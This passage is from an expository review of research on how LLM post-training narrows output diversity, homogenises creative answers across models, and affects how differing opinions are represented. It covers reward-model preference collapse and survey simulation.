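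The effect of a later stage also depends on the model it starts from. DPO barely changes Think, which has little diversity left to lose. The same RLVR method slightly increases diversity in Think and slightly reduces it in Instruct. Some effects on individual tasks are larger than these averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's RLVR stage alone removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity.

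RL-Zero kept 93 percent of the diversity partly because it resembles the base model in most other ways, so the figure doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless or that the supervised stages do all the damage. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models got between 50 and 61 percent right at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. On story prompts, a judge model preferred the RL-Zero versions to the base model about half of the time, and preferred Think and Instruct to the base model more than 97 percent of the time. The type of reward also mattered. Training on code, where a program passes or fails its tests, kept 88 percent of the diversity on average, while training on instructions with checkable constraints kept 99 percent.

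### Removed errors and lost alternatives

One interpretation of these figures is that post-training removes little besides the base model's errors. Karouzos and colleagues cite Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) for this view.

There is good evidence that some of the entropy lost in post-training was probability on wrong answers. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B and its instruction-tuned version on science and mathematics exam questions, first at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, then at temperature 1 with no cut-off. The base model's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 63.5 percent, while the tuned model's fell only from 78.5 to 75.9. The second setting sampled more of the base model's distribution, and much of the resulting output was wrong.

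Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all responses with that of only the correct ones, which shows how much of the loss comes from removing errors. On IFEval, a test of following instructions such as word limits, the base model's diversity score is 0.349 over all responses and 0.333 over the correct ones, while Instruct's scores are 0.154 and 0.155. Diversity fell almost as much among the correct responses as among all of them, so removing errors explains very little of the loss. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the base model scores 0.411 over all responses but only 0.123 over the correct ones, while Instruct scores 0.093 and 0.091. Most of the base model's diversity there came from programs that didn't work, so removing errors explains most of the loss.

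The researchers estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83 percent of the loss on IFEval, 57 to 64 percent on the mathematics tasks, 38 percent on MBPP (another set of programming problems) and less than 10 percent on HumanEval. So the objection holds for HumanEval but fails for IFEval, where many different responses can satisfy an instruction.

The 38 percent reported for MBPP doesn't match the averages in the study's appendix. Between the base model and Think, the MBPP score fell from 0.291 to 0.089 over all responses and from 0.196 to 0.064 over correct responses. By these averages, narrowing accounts for about 65 percent of the loss for Think, and 62 percent for Instruct. The study may have reported the share due to removed errors as the share due to narrowing. A separate measure, which compares the structure of working programs, also points to heavy narrowing on MBPP,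 where it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53.

The true share of narrowing on HumanEval could be higher than 10 percent. The method can compare correct responses only when a problem has at least two, and the base model solves few HumanEval problems (its success rate is 1.6 percent in one of the study's tables and 18 percent in another). Its variety among correct programs is therefore measured on a small set of problems, probably the easy ones, which may each have only one natural solution.

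One version of the quality-control view doesn't require correct answers to become more varied. As Karouzos and colleagues summarise it, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs. This can be compatible with narrowing, depending on how diversity is measured. Suppose a base model produces three usable stories in 16 attempts, all different, and a tuned model produces 15 usable stories of four kinds. Any two usable stories from the base model will differ, while two from the tuned model may be of the same kind. But someone who asks for 16 drafts gets four kinds of usable story from the tuned model and only three from the base model. For someone worried that millions of users will receive similar stories, the similarity between usable stories matters more than the number of kinds in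 each batch.

### The effect on majority voting

Majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one, helps less when a model's answers vary less. On GSM8K, a vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent and Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4. Karouzos and colleagues explain that 16 nearly identical answers carry little more information than one. But Think was already right 93 percent of the time and had little room to improve, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that less varied answers caused the smaller gain.

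A better test compares models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and a version of Think that answered without reasoning both got about 49 percent right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Varied answers seem to make voting more useful, although the two models also differ in other ways.

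Voting can also lower accuracy. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, it was less accurate than a single answer for every model tested. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to collapse onto a wrong answer. But the base model's accuracy also fell, from 10.0 to 8.6 percent, so a popular misconception can win the vote even without post-training.

### Switching off the visible reasoning

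Karouzos and colleagues found that making the Think models skip their written reasoning did not restore the diversity of their answers on any task. They were testing whether the answers resemble each other because the reasoning leads them to the same conclusion, so they inserted an empty reasoning section to make the model answer straight away. On GSM8K, the diversity score barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052, while accuracy fell by 18 points. On the hardest mathematics and on HumanEval, accuracy fell by 32 points. They conclude that the diversity collapse is in the model's weights and is not imposed by the reasoning format.

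The paper's own scores contradict the last part. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Think's diversity rose from 0.091 with reasoning to 0.220 without it, most of the way back to the base model's 0.279. For summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But quality fell without reasoning. A judge model preferred Think's news summaries to the reference summaries 98 percent of the time when Think reasoned first, and only 50 percent when it didn't. Much of the recovered diversity may therefore come from bad summaries, so removing reasoning is a poor way to restore it. Even so, the claim about weights is well supported for mathematics and less so for summarisation.

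The study also does not measure variation in reasoning. Two samples that reach the same answer through different reasoning count as identical, so a model's reasoning could vary more than its final answers do.

### What the chat template contributes

Assistants normally receive a prompt inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. SFT data use the same markers, so a model may learn to associate them with a particular way of answering. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Price of Format* by giving five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with the full template and with no template, across nine tasks.

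The bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 combinations. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it doubled the mean pairwise distance on one set of short stories, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, Yun and colleagues asked for 1,024 random news headlines. With the template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science, while the bare instruction also produced headlines about sport, health and politics. The effect appears in a Tülu 3 model that had only been through SFT, so it doesn't require preference training.

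To see which part of the template reduced variety, Yun and colleagues replaced its markers with meaningless ones, then removed them all except the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both changes restored a little variety, but only a prompt with no dialogue structure restored most of it. They also found that the template lowers token entropy early in the response, where Yang and colleagues found the largest gap between base and tuned models.

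These scores don't account for quality. Without the template, a tuned model may continue the instruction instead of following it, which could account for some of the extra variety. Even so, the size of the effect suggests that post-training doesn't simply delete alternatives, since the same weights produce much more varied text when the familiar template is missing. Janus had noticed something similar in text-davinci-002, which gave a fairly flat distribution of random numbers when the prompt looked like a Python session, but not when the same code appeared inside a chat.

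Together with the experiment on opening words, this suggests that a good part of the narrowing depends on context. Post-training ties a narrow distribution to the signs of an assistant conversation, and a base model also narrows when given similar signs. Yang and colleagues used the official chat templates for the tuned models, as most users' software does, so the two- to five-fold fall they measured in the branching factor combines the effects of the weights and the template.

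### Why the measures disagree about the stage

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The story-writing scores that Karouzos and colleagues report for the Think line show that three measures can differ widely on the same responses. The contradiction score in the last column comes from a classifier that compares pairs of responses. The score is 0 if the two responses imply each other, 1 if they are unrelated, and higher if they contradict each other.

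| Checkpoint | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 1.16 |
| After SFT | 0.73 | 0.24 | 1.13 |
| After DPO | 0.83 | 0.21 | 1.18 |
| After RLVR | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.12 |

SFT more than triples the variety of wording in the stories but removes over half the variety of meaning, while the contradiction score barely changes. A researcher who counted only distinct phrases would conclude that SFT made the stories more diverse. The contradiction score is probably the least informative of the three measures for fiction. Sentences about different characters neither imply nor contradict each other, so the score stays near 1 whether or not the plots are alike.

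Measuring losses as a percentage of the base model's diversity also makes earlier stages look more destructive, because later stages start with less diversity to remove. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38 percent of the base model's diversity and DPO removed 23 percent. But only 62 percent remained when DPO began, so DPO removed 37 percent of what was left, nearly the same proportion as SFT. In the Think line, SFT still removed a larger proportion than DPO, which removed only about a tenth of what remained after SFT.

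*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) measures style rather than spread. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each one's frequency in model output by its frequency in human text. On these ratios, four instruction-tuned models did not differ significantly from their base models, with every p-value above 0.25. Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not increase the divergence from human style.

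The mean ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and for the small OLMo model it rose from 8 times the human rate to 105. Over four-fifths of that 105 comes from headers, which the tuned model used about 2,100 times as often as they appeared in the human texts. With 24 features that vary this much, even a large change can fail a significance test, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that instruction tuning leaves style unchanged. Feature rates also don't measure how much a model's outputs differ from each other, since a model could use headers and semicolons at the human rate and still tell the same story every time.

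The measured fall in the branching factor also depends on sampling settings. The two- to five-fold fall holds at temperature 1. When Yang and colleagues measured Llama-3-70B at temperature 0.6 on science and mathematics exam questions, the base model had a branching factor of 1.31 and the tuned model 1.28. The gap is small because the sampler has already removed most of the base model's unlikely tokens at that setting. But the factor applies at every token, so over a 200-token response the base model still has roughly a hundred times as many effective responses.

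## Similar answers in open-ended and creative tasks

When a prompt such as "Write a metaphor about time" has many good answers, one model may repeat itself, and different models may also repeat each other. Suppose one model compares time to a river in 80 percent of its replies, and another provider's model compares it to a thief just as often. A user who wants a different metaphor can switch models. But if both models choose the river 80 percent of the time, switching doesn't help, because two replies will both use the river with probability 0.64 whether they come from one model or from two.

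### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) measured both kinds of repetition. The researchers used GPT-4o to search WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for prompts that allow many good answers, and collected 26,070. Over half asked for creative content, and 15 percent asked for ideas. The researchers ran more than 70 models on 100 of these prompts and report detailed results for 25 models. Each model wrote 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The researchers embedded the responses and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. This average equals one minus the mean pairwise cosine distance.

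The average similarity between answers from a single model exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between answers from different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, had an average similarity of 0.81, and both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

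The paper's figures show more repetition within each model than between models, although the paper emphasizes the similarity between models. The average similarity within one model is about 0.86, calculated from the midpoints of the similarity bands the paper reports. Consulting several models therefore adds some variety, though less than one might expect from models made by separate companies.

It isn't clear why the models agree. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination from machine-written text as causes, but don't test either. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated commentary, argues that developers use ChatGPT's output so widely that even models without RLHF imitate its sameness. Models may also agree because they learned from the same human writing.

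### The missing human baseline

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of responses to different prompts, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to this baseline because any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. Answering the same question therefore explains much of the measured similarity, but not all of it.

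They also dispute the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which the time metaphors appeared to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. When a language model labelled the original models' responses by content, rivers appeared in 90 percent and weaving in 3 percent. The description was wrong, but one dominant metaphor shows no more variety than two. In a newer set of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of responses.

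Time, though, was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the responses that the labelling model could classify.

Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so models that favour it may reflect human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that a language model had written most of them. Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison with unrelated prompts as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

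### How reward models rate equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automatic raters recognise that different answers can be equally good. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs. They correlated these judgements with scores from six reward models, four judge models and 56 ordinary language models. The scores from the ordinary language models were based on the probability the model assigned to the response. The correlations were lower when the responses were of similar quality and when the human raters disagreed.

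The researchers conclude that reward models favour one answer over others that people like equally well. This would matter in training, because under a weak KL penalty a small reward gap can make one answer far more likely than another. But lower correlation is weak evidence for this conclusion. Removing the best and worst responses leaves less real difference in quality to detect, which lowers the correlation for any imperfect rater. A more direct test would measure how much a reward model's scores differ between answers that people rate the same.

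### Random choice and poetry before and after post-training

Measuring what post-training changed requires a comparison with the base model. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the first test, each model was asked 1,500 times for a random integer from 0 to 10. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and their distributions were roughly ten times further from uniform than the base models'. The base models also chose 7 most often, though by much less, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference.

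When asked for ten numbers at once, the post-trained models spread their choices more evenly but avoided repeating any number, as people do when they try to look random. A random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeats, as did the base models' sequences, but the post-trained models most often produced none.

Predictability is a disadvantage in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play hide-and-seek with seven hiding places against a program that knew each model's probabilities and always searched the most likely place. A player choosing uniformly at random would have a win rate 71 percentage points above its loss rate. The difference was 51 points for the 70-billion-parameter base model, 6 points for a version with only SFT, and −38 points for Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

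In the much smaller poetry test, crowdworkers compared four-line poems on four topics, with five poems per topic from the base model and from each of two post-trained models. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most preferred poem on one, and the most pleasant poem on none. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward learned from such preferences would do little to encourage originality, which fits the typicality bias that earlier work found in human ratings. The result is suggestive at best, because the test covered only four topics. It also measured how original individual poems seemed, rather than how much a model's poems differed from each other.

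In all these tests, the post-trained models received prompts in their own chat template and the base models did not. Some of the gap may therefore come from the template, which can make output less varied on its own.

### Counting different answers that are worth having

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts. They treated two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. To apply this rule, they labelled 1,000 pairs by hand and trained a classifier, which agreed with human labels on 79 percent of test pairs.

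The utility score models a user who asks for another answer with probability 0.8 after each one. Only new answers add to the score. Each adds its quality, as rated by a reward model, but later answers count for less because the user may already have stopped.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
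| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models tended to give more varied answers than larger ones in the same family. Much of the smallest Llama's variety was of little use, since the model's utility was below GPT-4o's. But the smallest Gemma had the highest utility of the 20 models tested, so errors can't fully explain why smaller models gave more varied answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also reports that SFT reduces variety more in larger models.

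Unlike *Artificial Hivemind*, NoveltyBench has a narrow human baseline, for which eight of its authors answered 100 of the prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of most models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the replies the paper prints. The models came close to human variety when they were shown their earlier answers and told to give a different one, so they were able to produce other answers.

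These scores are old, with the newest entries on NoveltyBench's *Leaderboard* dating from March 2025. The leaderboard's counts of different answers are also exactly one higher than the paper's for every model, with no explanation. *Design Creativity Bench* (2026) offers related evidence on newer models, from interface design. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each satisfied about 99 percent of the requirements in the design briefs, slightly more than the human reference at 98 percent. However, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5 and the human reference 92.3 on an overall measure that gives half its weight to diversity. On this scale, 50 is the average model and 10 points is one standard deviation.

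That overall score is a weak measure of whether a model repeats itself. Half of the score is for diversity, and that half is 90 percent originality and only 10 percent the range of a model's own designs. GPT-6 Astra came first overall among the models despite ranking 15th for range.

### Sameness in the structure of stories

Stories can differ in wording and even in subject while following the same pattern. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a study at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examined two such patterns: how a story's emotions rise and fall, and what type of opening it has. Both became less varied after post-training, even with training techniques designed to preserve diversity. The study's preliminary explanation is that the reward implicitly favors certain patterns, and training exploits and amplifies that preference. A technique that rewards different words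 or distant embeddings could miss this, since a model can earn that reward and still give every story the same type of opening.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured story structure at each stage of training. They cut off human stories partway through and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, with smaller sets from writing workshops and a self-publishing site. They measured a story's rhythm by calculating how much its meaning changed from each sentence to the next and how uneven those changes were. Human writers tend to dwell on one subject and then jump to another, which makes the changes uneven.

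On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's steps were 8 percent less uneven than the human authors'. The gap grew to 15 percent after SFT and about 22 percent by the end of post-training, so over a third of the final gap was present before post-training began. The comparison between the base and SFT models also includes a change of prompt, because only the later checkpoints received a chat template and an instruction to continue the story.

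Post-training also made neutral sentences more common and surprise, curiosity and conflict less common. The post-trained model continued literary and amateur fiction in much the same style, and the difference in style between the two was over 90 percent smaller than in the human originals. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's stories became less varied in meaning. The loss here is more specific, because the opening of each story gave the model a different style to follow.

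### Effects on people who write with a model

Experiments suggest that some of the similarity in model outputs carries over into the work people produce with a model's help, even though people choose, edit and reject what it suggests. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' summary, Padmakumar and He (2024) found that writing with an instruction-tuned model made the content of the resulting texts less diverse. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) reported a similar effect when people used language models to come up with ideas.

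According to Li and colleagues, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that help from AI improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. For example, if ten writers each have a different idea that would earn a rating of 5, and a model offers all of them the same idea, worth a 6, every writer does better by accepting it, but the group goes from ten ideas to one. Neither a writer looking only at their own story nor a researcher rating stories one at a time will see this loss.

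Later work has found related effects in other kinds of writing. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) cites Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), who report that AI suggestions push writing towards Western styles. Moon and colleagues (2025) report that recent college admissions essays are deeply similar despite varied wording. These results make a shared loss of variety plausible, but its size probably depends on how much of the text or the idea comes from the model.

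### Tasks that call for consistency

Jain and colleagues argue that similar answers are a problem only in some tasks. They divide requests into eight types and define what counts as a meaningful difference for each. A mathematics problem should have one answer, for example, though it may help to see different ways of reaching it. Responses to a story request can differ in plot, setting or tone.

Asking a model for diverse responses can introduce wrong answers if the instructions ignore the type of task. When the researchers used general instructions to diversify five responses to a question with one correct answer, the responses contained two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. Instructions written for the type of task kept the answer the same across responses in the three commercial models they tested.

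They also found that general measures of diversity match human judgement less well than measures suited to the task. In a study with 22 annotators and 105 pairs of responses, language-model judges that were told what should vary in each type of task had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for NoveltyBench's classifier. By the task-specific measures, their method made GPT-4o's responses more varied with almost no loss of quality, though the loss was more noticeable for open-weight models. This comparison probably favours their method, since the prompts told the model to vary the same features that the judges looked for.

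The argument for consistency is strong for facts but harder to apply to advice. NoveltyBench (Zhang et al.) points out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably give the same answer each time, while a group of people would name many cars. A model that always recommends the RAV4 is as consistent as one person, but everyone who asks it gets the same recommendation.

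## Representation of differing views

A model that recommends the same car to everyone does limited harm, but similar uniformity on a contested question puts one opinion into nearly every answer. What a model should do instead is less clear, because treating disagreement fairly could mean several things.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism. Suppose 60% of a town's residents favour closing its main street to cars, 40% oppose it, and people ask a model whether to close it. Under Overton pluralism, named after the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, each response presents all the reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, the model argues for whichever side the user requests. Under distributional pluralism, the model's responses match the views of a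 population, so about 60 out of 100 would favour closure and 40 would oppose it.

Overton pluralism suits advice, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and placing a fringe view beside a well-supported one can create false balance. Steerable pluralism suits personal assistants, though asking a model to answer as a member of some group can produce a stereotype. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys, but someone has to choose the population, and the model reproduces harmful opinions as often as that population holds them. Sorensen and colleagues note that one model may not be able to satisfy all three. In the town example, a model that always presents both sides never produces the 60 separate answers in favour.

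### How one reward can erase a minority

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is the logistic function also used in DPO. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5. At its optimum, KL-penalised training then multiplies the reference model's odds of A to B by exp(ln 1.5/β) = 1.5^(1/β).

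| Reference model's split between A and B | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 10/90 | 14/86 | 86/14 |
| 90/10 | 93/7 | 99.8/0.2 |

Only one cell of the table reproduces the raters' split, the one with a uniform reference model and β = 1. With a weaker penalty (β below 1), the answer preferred by a modest majority gets almost all of the probability. With β = 1 and a skewed reference model, the result mostly reflects the reference model, even where the raters disagree with that model.

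Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that even a perfect reward model would not prevent it, because the skew can come from the reference model. When they sampled two responses to the same prompt from a reference model based on Llama-2-7B, it often gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

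They suspect that response length explains part of this, since every extra token lowers the probability of a response. If so, the skew is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. An opinion's share of a model's output is the total probability of all the responses that express it, so an opinion that takes many words to express can have a large share even though each wording is rare.

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the entropy of the model's responses. The optimal model then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(R(y)), so the split in the example is 60/40 whatever the reference model's split. The plain version failed badly on OPT-1.3B, a small open model. Its perplexity was about 2,344, compared with 7 under ordinary RLHF, and high perplexity indicates unnatural text. The entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over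 all possible token sequences, most of which are gibberish.

Xiao and colleagues applied the entropy bonus only to responses with high enough probability under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this lowered the average divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but raised perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. Reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the closer match to preferences did not bring more varied text.

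Preference matching can also distort the distribution of opinions because it treats each response as a separate option. Suppose that B comes in two equally good wordings, and 60 percent of raters prefer A to either one. The formula gives the three responses weights of 1.5, 1 and 1, so A's share is 43 percent, whereas it would be 60 percent if B had only one wording.

### Different groups behind the same average

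The reward gap also can't show why raters disagree. A 60/40 split could come from raters who all slightly favour A, or from two groups, one that always prefers A and one that always prefers B. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. It also proves a lower bound on how much worse the resulting model serves a group than a model trained for that group would. The bound grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences differ more from those of other groups.

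In one experiment, most simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on the combined preferences wrote positive reviews and ignored length. The same study proposes estimating a separate reward for each group and then maximising the reward of the worst-off group. This protects minorities but does not aim at proportional representation. No single model can be ideal for two groups that want opposite answers to the same prompt, so some shortfall is unavoidable.

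*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that the mix of rater types cannot be identified from pairwise choices alone, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

With more than two answers, the one most raters rank first doesn't always get the highest reward. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the standard loss ranks answers like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank A first, B second and C last, while 40 percent rank B first, C second and A last. A beats both B and C 60 percent of the time, so it averages 60 percent. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, so it averages 70 percent and gets the highest reward. Under a weak penalty, the trained model would then mostly give B, although 60 percent of raters prefer A.

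### Early evidence from opinion surveys

Researchers can use opinion surveys to compare a model's answers with those of a known population. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They measured the probability that each of nine models gave to each answer option, and compared these distributions with those of the public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score runs from 0 to 1 (a perfect match) and treats neighbouring options on an answer scale as closer than distant ones.

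A poor score can come from a shift in the average opinion, a loss of spread, or both. If half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, a model that always answers 3 has the right average but no spread. A model that answers 1 in 90 percent of cases has the wrong average and too little spread.

The group scores show both problems in OpenAI's models. The base model davinci scored 0.772 for its match with very conservative respondents and 0.774 for its match with liberal ones. The RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721. The wider gap between the groups reflects the shift, which favours liberals. The match with liberals still fell by 0.053, although a shift towards liberal opinion should by itself have raised it.

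The likely reason is that text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 percent of the probability to one option. Its distributions resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates rather than the mixture of answers these groups gave. For example, it expressed over 99 percent approval of Joe Biden. Asking the models to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly, and disparities between groups remained in every model.

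Santurkar and colleagues relied on the companies' incomplete descriptions of their models, so their comparison doesn't show which stage of training caused the change. Sorensen and colleagues then compared several open base models with their post-trained versions. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the answers of Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and those of Americans surveyed, which is 0 for identical distributions, rose from 0.37 for the base model to 0.53 for the post-trained version. The post-trained version was further from human answers in nearly every comparison. The clearest exception was a pair of OpenAI models on a personality test, but the researchers could not confirm that one was the base model of the other.

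### Sampled answers and stated distributions

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and distinguished two ways of simulating opinion. In emulation, the model answers as one survey participant after another, and the researchers tally the answers. In estimation, the model directly gives the percentage of people who would choose each answer. They used 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey, with answers from the general public and from six groups such as Democrats and Protestants. For emulation, the models replied in free text, and a judge model assigned each reply to one of four options.

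| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

*Each figure is the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution, so lower is better.*

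Base models were much better at emulation, even though the post-trained models ran at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model with no public base version for comparison, scored 0.142. Post-training evidently leaves much of the model's knowledge of public opinion intact, but the model's own answers stop reflecting it. This fits the earlier finding that instruction-tuned models cannot sample from distributions they can describe.

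Part of the base models' advantage may come simply from spreading their answers across the options, since assigning 25 percent to every option scores 0.271, about the same as the base models. They did better than equal percentages on a measure that also counts how far each answer is from the right place on the scale. There they scored between 0.42 and 0.46, compared with 0.58 for equal percentages and 0.57 to 0.70 for the post-trained models.

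Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Grief-Albert and colleagues link the doubling to stereotyped personas, but a loss of variation within each group could cause it on its own. If Democrats split 60/40 on a question and Republicans 40/60, the groups differ by 20 percentage points. If a model gives each group's majority answer 95 percent of the time, the simulated groups differ by 90 points.

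*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that stated distributions are more accurate. It compared models with the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers was 0.011 to 0.023 when the models gave a whole distribution, and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models tend to be more accurate on questions where people disagree, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agree. This would be expected if base models' answers are spread out and instruction-tuned models' answers are concentrated.

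Comparing averages can hide these failures. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the ranking of 22 questions by average simulated answer matched the real ranking fairly well (correlation 0.71), but the simulated answers had a variance of only 0.06, compared with 0.10 among real respondents. Fine-tuning on survey data raised the variance to 0.09, but a statistical test still found that the simulated and real answers were distributed differently on at least 21 of the 22 questions. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, found a similar mismatch in simulated purchases of instant noodles, and asking the models to reason explicitly made it worse. Neither study compares base and post-trained models, so neither shows whether post-training caused the mismatch.

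### Adopting a requested view

A narrow default would matter less if users could reliably ask for something else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether one-sided training also affects a model's ability to give a different view on request. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring personal autonomy and one favouring the group. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then instructed them to favour the other.

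After SFT on a small part of the first pass through the data, the models took the favoured side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at following instructions to take the opposite side. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, which were stronger with a weaker KL penalty. Both effects extended to topics left out of training.

In most failures, the models could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, they identified the matching answer but refused to give it. When the researchers fine-tuned the models only to identify it, the models regained much of the lost ability and their default barely changed. This suggests developers could keep a chosen default without giving up steerability. Some models could still argue for the opposite side in their own words after they stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions, although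 this ability later declined too.

The training was deliberately extreme, since every example in the main runs favoured the same side, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims. But evidence from released models supports the same conclusion. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models examples such as one person's earlier survey answers and asked them to predict the next one. Instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. They could still generally learn from examples in a prompt, since they were worse in only 2 of 24 comparisons on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, but they had more trouble using examples that conflicted with their existing tendencies.

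### Several views in one response

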